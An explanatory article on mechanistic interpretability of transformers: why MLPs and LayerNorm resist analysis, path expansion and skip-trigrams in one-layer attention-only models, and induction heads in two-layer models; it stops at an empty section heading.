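# Attention-only transformers and LayerNorm removal as simplifications for circuit analysis

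## The parts of a transformer and why some of them are hard to analyse

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. Given a piece of text, it calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Engineers choose its layout, but an automatic training process sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that control the calculation. Nobody knows in advance what procedure those weights will carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by examining the network's internals.

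Whole transformers are hard to study in this way, so researchers often work on simplified ones. The parts they usually remove are the MLP layers, which process each word separately, and layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales the numbers that pass between layers. They chose these parts because of the mathematics of the full model.

### From tokens to logits

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. An encoder processed the source sentence, and a decoder produced the translation. GPT-type language models keep only the decoder.

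Such a model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix, W_E, holds one learned vector for each entry, and the model looks up the vector for each token in the text. In the original transformer, these vectors had 512 numbers. This lookup is a matrix multiplication. If t is a vector with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else, then W_E·t is the token's embedding.

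The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so after the last layer the stream at any position is a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers can affect one another only through it. The stream is the sum of the token embedding and the layers' outputs, so researchers can split the model's final state into contributions with known origins.

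Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel (eight in the original transformer), and each head multiplies the stream vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The calculation for one position then goes like this:

1. The head takes the dot product of this position's query with the key of every position up to and including this one. Later positions are off limits, since otherwise the model could simply copy the token it has to predict.
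2. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's length. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the next step nearly insensitive to small changes, which slows learning.
3. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to one.
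4. It averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream.

A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it writes to the residual stream from the positions it attends to.

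These steps do not depend on word order, except that a position cannot attend to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional signal to each embedding. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained add it only when computing queries and keys, which keeps it out of the residual stream.

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) handles each position by itself. It computes

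MLP(x) = W₂·f(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ spreads the stream vector over a larger set of neurons, f is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ brings the result back to the stream's width. The original transformer had 2,048 neurons per layer and used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many later models use GeLU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the usual division of labour: attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. They also list newer variants of both parts, such as the gated MLPs in Llama 3 and the "mixture of experts" layers in DeepSeek-V3.

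An unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final stream vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured a loss of 3.10 nats on web text for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. This means the model gave the true token a geometric mean probability of about 4.5%. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats would raise that probability by roughly a tenth, to about 5%.

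### What a circuit is

The word "circuit" comes from work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, made up of features (properties of the input that the network represents) and the weighted connections between them. One example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a particular angle. It takes input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5×5 grid of weights that covers neighbouring places in the image. The strong positive weights in the grid lie in the shape of the curve, so the neuron becomes active when the earlier detectors respond to pieces of curve at the right places along an arc.

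Reading an algorithm from the weights means that someone who knows what the two neurons respond to can see from the weights how one builds on the other, for any image, without running the network. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test because a vague or partly wrong account would not have been enough to build from.

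The term "circuit" has been used more loosely since then, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that its precise definition varies across the literature. A common alternative definition relies on ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. For example, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a circuit as a minimal part of the network that keeps the model's performance on a task, within a set margin, after researchers ablate everything else. Such a circuit identifies the components that matter for one set of examples, but it may not show what those components compute, which is what people read weights to find out.

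### Why a nonlinear step stops the multiplication

A single weight in a transformer is close to meaningless. An entry in a head's key matrix, for example, connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one coordinate of a key vector, and neither coordinate stands for anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, gives the same model. Each token and logit, however, corresponds to a definite word or word fragment, so the natural plan is to multiply matrices together until the product maps input tokens to output logits.

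A transformer with no layers at all shows the plan at its best. It embeds a token and unembeds it straight away:

logits = W_U·W_E·t

The product W_U·W_E is a table with a column for each possible current token and a row for each possible next token. Training pushes it towards the statistics of word pairs, such as the high chance that "Obama" follows "Barack". With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to look through, but each entry is easy to interpret.

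This works because both steps are linear. Applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results, and any sequence of linear maps is equivalent to a single map whose matrix is the product of their matrices.

With a ReLU between two matrices, a token's contribution can depend on which other tokens are present. For example, one token might raise a neuron's input by 1 and another lower it by 3. If the first token occurs alone, the neuron outputs 1. If both occur, the input is −2 and the output is 0. The first token contributes 1 in one text and nothing in the other, so no fixed table entry can record its contribution.

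A transformer has three nonlinear steps of this kind: the softmax in each attention head, the activation function in each MLP layer, and the division by the standard deviation in each LayerNorm. (The softmax that turns logits into probabilities comes after the stretch that researchers want to multiply out, so it does no harm.)

The attention softmax is manageable. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of an attention-only model, which is a transformer with attention layers and no MLP layers. We record all the attention weights in the first run and hold them at those values in the second. If we ignore LayerNorm, the logits in the second run are then a linear function of the tokens. The remaining nonlinearity is entirely in how the model determines where each head attends, which we can study separately.

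Elhage and colleagues found no comparable way to analyse the MLP layers. GeLU acts on every neuron separately, so a layer has thousands of small nonlinearities, whereas an attention head has a single set of attention weights. An analyst would have to work out what individual neurons respond to, and Elhage and colleagues had little success with that. They built models without MLP layers partly for this reason, and called the gap a major weakness of their work.

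### LayerNorm and its scale

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the third nonlinear step. In the form that transformers use today, it takes a stream vector x with d entries and computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

μ = (1/d)·Σ xᵢ and σ = √((1/d)·Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries and σ is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a shorter version, RMSNorm, which is the same formula without the centring:

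RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/√((1/d)·Σ xᵢ² + ε)

Models use normalization because it keeps activations and gradients at a workable size, which makes training faster and more stable. It is less clear why it helps so much. Zhang and Sennrich mention several rival explanations, including that it stops activations from growing without limit and that it smooths the loss landscape.

Most of LayerNorm can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices, because subtracting the mean is a linear operation and the gain and bias are fixed once training ends. The LN scale, σ, cannot be merged because the model computes it separately for each vector, which makes the normalization nonlinear. Ba and colleagues showed that multiplying a single input by a constant does not change the normalized output, whereas a linear map would multiply the output by the same constant.

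The older method of batch normalization does not cause this trouble, because it uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so the whole operation can be merged into the weights. In LayerNorm, the mean subtraction can be merged too, but the rescaling cannot. Unfortunately, Zhang and Sennrich's experiments suggest that the rescaling is the useful part. RMSNorm, which keeps the rescaling and drops the mean subtraction, matched LayerNorm's results and cut running time by 7% to 64%.

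LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, so every component that writes to the stream can weaken or strengthen the effect of all the others. Suppose the stream has two entries and a head writes (1, −1), with nothing else there. The standard deviation is 1, so with a gain of 1 and no bias the next layer receives (1, −1). If another component also writes (3, −3), the stream becomes (4, −4) and the standard deviation becomes 4. The head's contribution to what the next layer receives shrinks to (0.25, −0.25), even though the head's output hasn't changed.

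GPT-2 and the models of Elhage and colleagues apply LayerNorm to the copy of the stream that each layer reads, which leaves the stream itself as a plain sum. The original transformer lacks this property because it normalized the stream after each addition.

Still, the LN scale is much easier to analyse than an MLP layer. At each position, each LayerNorm scales the vector by a single number, which changes its length but not its direction. This is probably why researchers have often left the scale out of their equations, which they could not do with the MLP layers because those hold two thirds of the parameters.

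### Three ways to simplify

Researchers can deal with a part that is hard to analyse by training a model without it, ignoring it in the algebra, or removing it from an already trained model.

Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers and trained attention-only models from scratch, so their findings about attention describe real, working networks. Those findings may not carry over to other models, because a network without MLP layers may use attention to solve a problem that an ordinary transformer solves in some other way. Checking this requires looking for the same mechanism in an ordinary transformer.

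Their models applied LayerNorm every time a layer read from the stream, but their equations left it out. The equations also left out biases, which can be rewritten as ordinary weights without changing the output, whereas leaving out the LayerNorm scale is an approximation. Barez and colleagues still make it in 2026, "for simplicity". This approach simplifies the description and leaves the model unchanged, so the risk is that the description is inaccurate. Researchers can check this fairly directly, at least in principle, by running the model and comparing its behaviour with what the equations predict.

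Training a model without LayerNorm is easy to confuse with working around LayerNorm in the analysis. Baroni and colleagues, for example, list the 2021 paper among works that trained models without LayerNorm, but that paper's appendix explains how its analysis worked around the LayerNorm in its models.

Baroni and colleagues took the third course. They replaced the LN scales in trained GPT-2 models with fixed numbers, one at a time, and trained the models a little further after each replacement to recover performance. The equations then hold exactly, but for an altered network. The further training may have changed some mechanisms to compensate for the replaced scales, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models as substitutes for the originals. Unlike training from scratch, this approach leaves the original model available for comparison. That comparison has to include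 the models' internal components. A similar loss is only weak evidence that the two models work alike, because different mechanisms can produce equally good predictions.

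## A one-layer attention-only model read as a table of word associations

Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers for two reasons. First, attention heads raised new problems because the image classifiers in earlier circuits research had nothing like them, and the mathematics of attention heads is cleanest when the model contains nothing else. Second, the researchers had had little success understanding neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They had some reason to hope for more, because the activation function should make each neuron more likely to have its own meaning.

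Elhage and colleagues use example models with zero, one or two attention layers. A layer typically has 12 heads with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and the residual stream has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. The one-layer model is the smallest of these that can use any word besides the current one. Elhage and colleagues claimed they could convert its raw weights into readable tables of word associations.

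### From word pairs to paths

The zero-layer model, logits = W_U·W_E·t, cannot move information between positions, so it always makes the same prediction after "in", whatever the earlier text. Its best table would hold the logarithms of the word-pair frequencies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a stream of 768 numbers, that table has 2.5 billion entries, but W_E and W_U together hold only about 77 million weights, so training can only approximate it.

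An attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. Let t_i be the token at position i, and let A^h_ij be the attention weight that head h, working at position i, gives to position j. The head takes the embedding W_E·t_j from every position up to i, multiplies each one by W_V and W_O, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights. The logits at position i are then

logits_i = W_U·(W_E·t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij·W_O^h·W_V^h·W_E·t_j)

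Multiplying out the bracket gives

logits_i = W_U·W_E·t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij·(W_U·W_O^h·W_V^h·W_E)·t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from the tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. Each head adds one more term, so a model with 12 heads has 13 terms. (The formula leaves out LayerNorm, as their equations do.)

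The heads' terms add, which is not obvious from the usual description of attention, where the heads' results are joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products to the stream gives exactly the same output.

The direct path has the same form as the zero-layer model, but it doesn't have to represent all the word-pair statistics. Heads can attend to the current token as well as to earlier ones, so they can represent some of these statistics while the direct path represents the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) starts from the same expansion for a model with a single head.

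### The QK and OV circuits

Each head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V have the shape 64 × 768, and W_O has the shape 768 × 64. They only ever act in pairs, so they can be combined and then extended to the vocabulary at both ends:

| Matrix | Product | Shape | Meaning of one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_QK | W_Qᵀ·W_K | 768 × 768 | none by itself |
| W_OV | W_O·W_V | 768 × 768 | none by itself |
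| Expanded QK circuit | W_Eᵀ·W_QK·W_E | 50,000 × 50,000 | how strongly one current token scores one source token |
| Expanded OV circuit | W_U·W_OV·W_E | 50,000 × 50,000 | how much one source token, at full attention, changes the logit of one next token |

The "source" is the token the head attends to. Dividing the QK scores by the usual scaling factor, here √64, and then applying the softmax gives the attention weights.

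The sinusoidal position signal in the queries and keys adds terms to the attention scores, and a few heads depend mainly on position. For example, one head attends to either the current token or the previous one. This is possible because shifting the signal by a fixed number of positions rotates it, and W_QK can contain that rotation.

The expansion also shows why freezing the attention pattern makes the logits linear in the tokens. Suppose a text ends in "in", and a head gives an earlier "keep" a weight of 0.8. That "keep" then adds 0.8 times its column of the expanded OV circuit to the logits. Every other token contributes the same way, so with the attention weights fixed, the logits are a sum of table columns multiplied by constants. The formula is exact for the text the weights came from. Replacing "keep" with another word makes the real model calculate new attention weights, and the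 frozen version no longer matches it.

### Skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues use the term "skip-trigram" for a source token, a later token that attends strongly to it, and a next token whose logit the source raises. A skip-trigram has the form "source … current → next", where the gap can be any length. In one of their examples, "Israel … K → nes", the token "K" attends to an earlier "Israel", which raises the logit of "nes". This continues the word "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

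To find skip-trigrams, they chose a source token and looked up its largest entries in both tables. In one example, which *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* covers in detail, the source token is "perfect". The tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" attend strongly to it. Full attention to "perfect" mostly raises the logit of "perfect" itself, and to a lesser extent those of "super", "absolute" and "pure".

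Most heads in the one-layer models use a large part of their capacity for this kind of copying. A token that has occurred once raises its own logit, but mainly after tokens it could plausibly follow. An earlier "lambda" leads to "$\lambda$", the LaTeX code for the Greek letter, and an earlier "nbsp" leads to "&nbsp", the HTML code for a non-breaking space.

Some heads partly specialise in copying words that are tokenised differently when no space comes before them. Tokens usually include the space before a word, so " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the name splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token.

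Elhage and colleagues describe copying as a primitive form of in-context learning, which means using the text so far to improve predictions of what comes next. It is primitive because the tables don't record what came before "perfect" the last time it occurred. Using that information requires composition, in which one head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer.

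Adding the same number to all the QK scores of one current token doesn't change its attention, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. A score of 5 for "is" may therefore mean something quite different from a score of 5 for "provides". Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put different current tokens on one scale.

### Why "keep in mind" also produces "keep in bay"

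English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", often with other words between "keep" and the preposition. A head that learns both will also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Suppose the OV circuit gives "mind" and "bay" +3 each when the source is "keep", and both "in" and "at" attend to "keep" with a weight of 0.8. The logits of "mind" and "bay" then both rise by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, whether the current word is "in" or "at". A gain of 2.4 is large, since it multiplies a token's odds against any unaffected token by about 11.

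Different numbers would not solve the problem. The effect of a skip-trigram is a product of two factors:

effect(source, current, next) = attention(source, current) × OV(source, next)

Neither factor depends on both the current token and the next one. If "at" attended to "keep" with a weight of only 0.4, then "mind" and "bay" would each gain 1.2 after "at", so "keep at mind" would still be boosted as much as "keep at bay". *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* attributes this limit to the OV circuit, which receives only the source token and so cannot distinguish between skip-trigrams that share a source.

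A model can reduce the error in other ways. With two heads, one can attend from "in" and raise "mind" while the other attends from "at" and raises "bay". But a layer has only 12 heads, and there are far more phrases like these. The direct path could lower "bay" by 2.4 after "in", but it would do so in every text, even if "keep" had not occurred.

Elhage and colleagues call such errors "bugs" and often found them in the expanded weights. They thought the model probably gains more from the correct phrases than it loses on the wrong ones, but they did not measure how much the errors increase the loss. The result is still useful, because someone who saw only the model's output would struggle to explain why "bay" became more likely after "keep that in".

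An MLP layer after the attention layer could correct the error. At "in", the residual stream contains the embedding of "in" plus the head's output for "keep". Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +1 from each of these and a constant −1. Its activation is 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. If the neuron's output weight lowers "bay" by 2.4, it cancels the unwanted gain without changing the predictions for other texts. A second neuron can do the same for "at" and "mind".

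Path expansion still works up to the input of an MLP neuron. Elhage and colleagues show that this input, like the logits, is the sum of a direct term and one term per head, with the neuron's input weights in place of W_U. An analyst can therefore read from the weights which tokens raise or lower the neuron's input. The expansion stops at the activation function, which is nonlinear, so the weights on either side of it can't be multiplied together.

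### Tokens compete for attention

Elhage and colleagues describe the one-layer model as a bigram model (a table of adjacent word pairs) and several skip-trigram models. This description leaves out an important effect of the softmax. A head's attention weights at each position add up to one, so a token that draws more attention leaves less for the others.

Another invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, at "in", a head gives "keep" a score of 3 after the division by √64, and gives each of ten other tokens a score of 0. "Keep" then gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 10), or about 0.67, and with an OV entry of 3 it raises the logit of "mind" by 2.0. If the context also contains a token with a score of 6 whose column of the expanded OV circuit is all zeros, that token adds nothing to any logit itself, but the weight of "keep" falls to about 0.05 and the gain for "mind" to 0.14,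 almost eliminating the skip-trigram's effect.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in an aside that the attention pattern depends on all the tokens so far, but they do not pursue the consequences. Apart from the position terms and LayerNorm, the two tables and the softmax together determine what each head does, but a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths is not enough to determine it. Whether a large entry matters in practice depends on which other tokens tend to occur in the same texts, and that information is not in the weights alone.

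*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) provides some evidence that one-layer models can go beyond such a list. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. If every occurrence of a name had the same fixed effect, no table could reliably favour the name that occurs once over both the repeated name and names that are absent. A one-layer attention-only model with two heads still solves a version of the task with a fixed sentence template. The evidence is limited because a fixed template also lets the heads use position, so the model may not rely on competition for attention to solve the task.

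### Testing whether a head copies

Searching two tables of 2.5 billion entries for every head is slow, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single statistic that would show whether a head copies. They used the eigenvalues of the head's expanded OV circuit, M = W_U·W_OV·W_E. An eigenvector v of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M only rescales, so M·v = λ·v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is roughly what copying means. For example, v might contrast plural words with singular ones, so that attending to words in one group raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other.

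The calculation takes little compute even though M is enormous. M passes through the head's 64 value dimensions, so it has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying the same matrices in a different order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

As a baseline, random matrices have positive eigenvalues about as often as negative ones, and many of their eigenvalues are complex. The OV circuits of an untrained model have a similar mix. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree. Direct inspection of the expanded weights was consistent with this result.

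Elhage and colleagues did not regard the test as proof. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat. A small example with two tokens is

M = [[−1, 2], [−3, 4]]

where the columns are source tokens and the rows are next tokens. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but its top-left entry means that the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix copies "on average".

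*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also examines the diagonal of M, which contains each token's effect on its own logit, and counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These checks also pointed to copying, but they are not fully independent of the eigenvalues. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, so if the diagonal is strongly positive, the eigenvalues must have a positive sum.

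It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that help the model choose pronouns and verb forms by copying a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens. The test also uses only the OV circuit, so it cannot show when a head attends to the tokens it would copy.

### What it means to understand the model fully

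Elhage and colleagues say they understand one-layer attention-only models in the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. Every entry has a meaning and no "algorithmic mystery" remains, but there are far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

Path expansion makes the weights readable by expanding them into much larger tables. A single expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, which would take 79 years to read at one entry per second. With two tables for each of the twelve heads and one for the direct path, the total is 62.5 billion entries, nearly 800 times the model's roughly 79 million weights.

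A reader also can't always interpret each entry on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for an association only because another head already supplies it. They hoped that some way of decomposing the matrices would produce a shorter summary, and meanwhile searched for the largest entries.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) tests how far large entries can be trusted. The one-layer model it studies has an MLP layer, which Turner, Wu and Batson replaced for the analysis with a trained approximation with more interpretable units. The model has no normalization, so the path products need no correction for it. Multiplying out the weights turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million.

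On the direct path, which is almost the same product as in the 2021 models, the largest weight from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight can therefore only make predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute such weights to compression. In their model, 4,096 tokens share a stream of 256 numbers, so training cannot set the weight for each pair of tokens independently, and some pairs end up with large values that serve no purpose. Other paths outweighed this contribution, and it had little effect on the model's output. The largest weights are not always misleading. For one unit that responds to Chinese text, they pointed to the expected characters and punctuation.

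This weakens the case for reading skip-trigrams from the largest entries alone. The 2021 models compress their tables in a similar way, and Elhage and colleagues discuss examples they picked out as interesting. An entry like "Israel … K → nes" makes sense to a reader who knows the word, but a puzzling entry could be either an association the reader has not recognised or a by-product of compression. Distinguishing the two requires running the model on text.

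Turner, Wu and Batson estimated how much each weight affects the output probabilities over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Even so, nearly half of the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average. If we count only those with a statistically clear benefit, there are still tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem comes from describing the model token by token, and that a description in terms of groups, such as languages or parts of speech, might be much shorter.

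## A two-layer attention-only model and the discovery of induction heads

A second attention layer makes composition possible, because its heads read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. Without composition, the second layer would only add more heads for skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use composition mainly to repeat sequences that occurred earlier in the text. They named the heads that do this induction heads, and also found many of them in large models with MLP layers.

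### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, and an earlier head's output can enter through any of them:

- In Q-composition it enters the queries, so what the earlier head wrote at the current position affects where the later head attends.
- In K-composition it enters the keys, so what the earlier head wrote at a source position affects how much attention that position gets.
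- In V-composition it enters the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved once.

V-composition appears when we multiply out the logits, as in the one-layer case. With 12 heads per layer, the expansion has one direct path, 24 terms for single heads and 144 terms for pairs made up of a first-layer head h₁ and a second-layer head h₂. The term for a pair is

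Σ_j (A^h₂·A^h₁)_ij·(W_U·W_OV^h₂·W_OV^h₁·W_E)·t_j

where A^h is the grid of all of head h's attention weights. The term for a single head has the same form, a set of attention weights multiplied by a table that maps source tokens to next tokens. Each row of the product A^h₂·A^h₁ even adds up to one, as attention weights must. Elhage and colleagues therefore call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

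Q- and K-composition produce no such terms, because the earlier head's output goes into the attention scores and then through the softmax. Before the softmax, each score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms, because it combines two residual stream vectors that are each a sum of 13 parts (the embedding and 12 first-layer head outputs). But the softmax exponentiates the total, so the attention weights don't split into a separate contribution from each term. The later head remains a single head with a more complicated attention pattern.

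### The induction circuit, token by token

Suppose a text begins "plum door seven plum". A model that has noticed the repetition should predict "door". The circuit needs two heads, a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Match with the query "plum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start marker) | start marker | no |
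| 1 | plum | start marker | no |
| 2 | door | plum | yes |
| 3 | seven | door | no |
| 4 | plum | seven | no |

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends one token back and writes what it finds there into the stream. Position 2 now holds the embedding of "door" together with a record that "plum" came before it.
2. At position 4, the induction head computes its query from the embedding of the current token, "plum".
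3. It computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 2 therefore represents "plum", and the query matches it.
4. The induction head attends to position 2. Its values come from the embeddings, so it copies "door" and raises the logit of "door".

If the next token is "door", the query at position 5 matches the key at position 3, and the model predicts "seven". The circuit can continue this way for as long as the text repeats.

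The step that makes this possible is K-composition, which shifts the keys by one token. If the previous-token head gives its full attention to position j − 1, the relevant part of the score that position i gives to position j is

t_iᵀ·(W_Eᵀ·W_QK·W_OV^prev·W_E)·t_(j−1)

The product in brackets is another table of 50,000 × 50,000 entries. It records how strongly each current token attends to a position preceded by a given token. For induction, the diagonal entries should be large, because they correspond to positions preceded by the same token as the current one.

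In a long text, an induction head's attention score for the matching position has to be very large. If that position has a score of 8 and all others have 0, it gets over 99% of the attention in a five-token sequence but only about 59% in a full context of 2,048 tokens. When there is no match, induction heads attend to the start marker, which has a small value vector, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream.

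This minimal circuit treats recent and older matches the same. If "plum" has occurred three times before, followed once by "door" and twice by "rain", the head splits its attention equally among the three matches and raises "rain" about twice as much as "door". *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which constructs transformers by hand for specific tasks, lists a few variants of the induction task with slightly different solutions.

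Unlike the copying heads of one-layer models, an induction head copies an earlier word when the word before it matches the current one. It doesn't depend on learned statistics about which words go together, so it should work on unusual text too.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 is the same whatever word comes before "door", so the query at the last "plum" cannot single out that position.

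Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The proof uses a game in which Alice has k bits and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Alice doesn't know i, so her message must contain at least k bits.

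Any model that solves the induction task can also win this game. Alice and Bob write a sequence in which their symbols alternate and a question mark comes last. Bob's symbols are all 0, except for a question mark just before Alice's i-th bit. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, they get

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The final question mark has one earlier occurrence, and the token after that is 0, Alice's second bit.

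In a one-layer model, a head's output at the final position is a weighted average of value vectors. Each token's value vector and unnormalised weight depend only on that token, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can summarise her tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of their total weight, and Bob combines these with his own tokens to compute the head's output. For h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, her message has roughly h·m·p bits. That product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text for the model to solve the task. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width are enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Alice can't summarise her tokens this way in a two-layer model, because the second-layer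 key at each of them can depend on Bob's token next to it.

The proof allows any function after the attention step, so adding an MLP layer to the end of a one-layer model would not avoid the limit. However, the theorem describes how the required model size grows with context length, and it doesn't rule out induction in a one-layer model as large as the 2021 ones. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, h·m·p is about 147,000, far above the context length of 2,048. The theorem also doesn't address whether training would find a one-layer solution. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and others, who had trouble training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs suffice.

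### Evidence from a trained model

Elhage and colleagues analysed one two-layer model in detail. To find out which heads compose, they compared the size of a matrix product with the sizes of its factors. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^h₂·W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_QK^h₂‖·‖W_OV^h₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high value means that the later head's keys read from the directions in which the earlier head writes. They subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape give on average. In their original diagram, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and somewhat to the current token and the one two back.

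On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, these second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the next token, for instance inside the name "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a single famous paragraph is weak evidence, so they also tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help predict such text, but the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. This is good evidence for what the heads do, but other circuits could produce the same attention pattern.

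To check the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues reused the eigenvalue test for copying. The proposed circuit requires two tables to map tokens to themselves. The K-composition table must match the current token with an identical token just before the attended position, and the OV circuit must copy the token at the attended position. Both tables should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues. They plotted all the heads by how positive the two sets of eigenvalues were, and every induction head was in the extreme corner where both are positive.

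They had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, and considered whether this made the test circular. But the selection used only the size of the composition, and a large matrix could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. As before, the test shows matching and copying only on average.

They also wanted to make sure that they could ignore virtual heads. Each one might be negligible while all 144 together were important. Nobody can remove a virtual head by setting an activation to zero, because it exists only as a term in the expanded equations. They solved this by running the model several times:

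1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns, and save each head's output, but add nothing to the stream. Every head now reads only embeddings, and the loss is that of the direct path.
3. Run it once more with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output from step 2 to the stream. The loss now reflects the direct path and the single heads.
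4. Repeat, adding the outputs from step 3. This brings in the virtual heads made of two heads, which completes a two-layer model.

The difference in loss between consecutive runs gives the marginal effect of each order of terms. Virtual heads had only a small effect in this model, and second-layer heads made up most of the single heads' contribution. This result covers only V-composition, because the saved attention patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition. The induction circuit therefore works normally in every run.

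### A bug in the composition diagram

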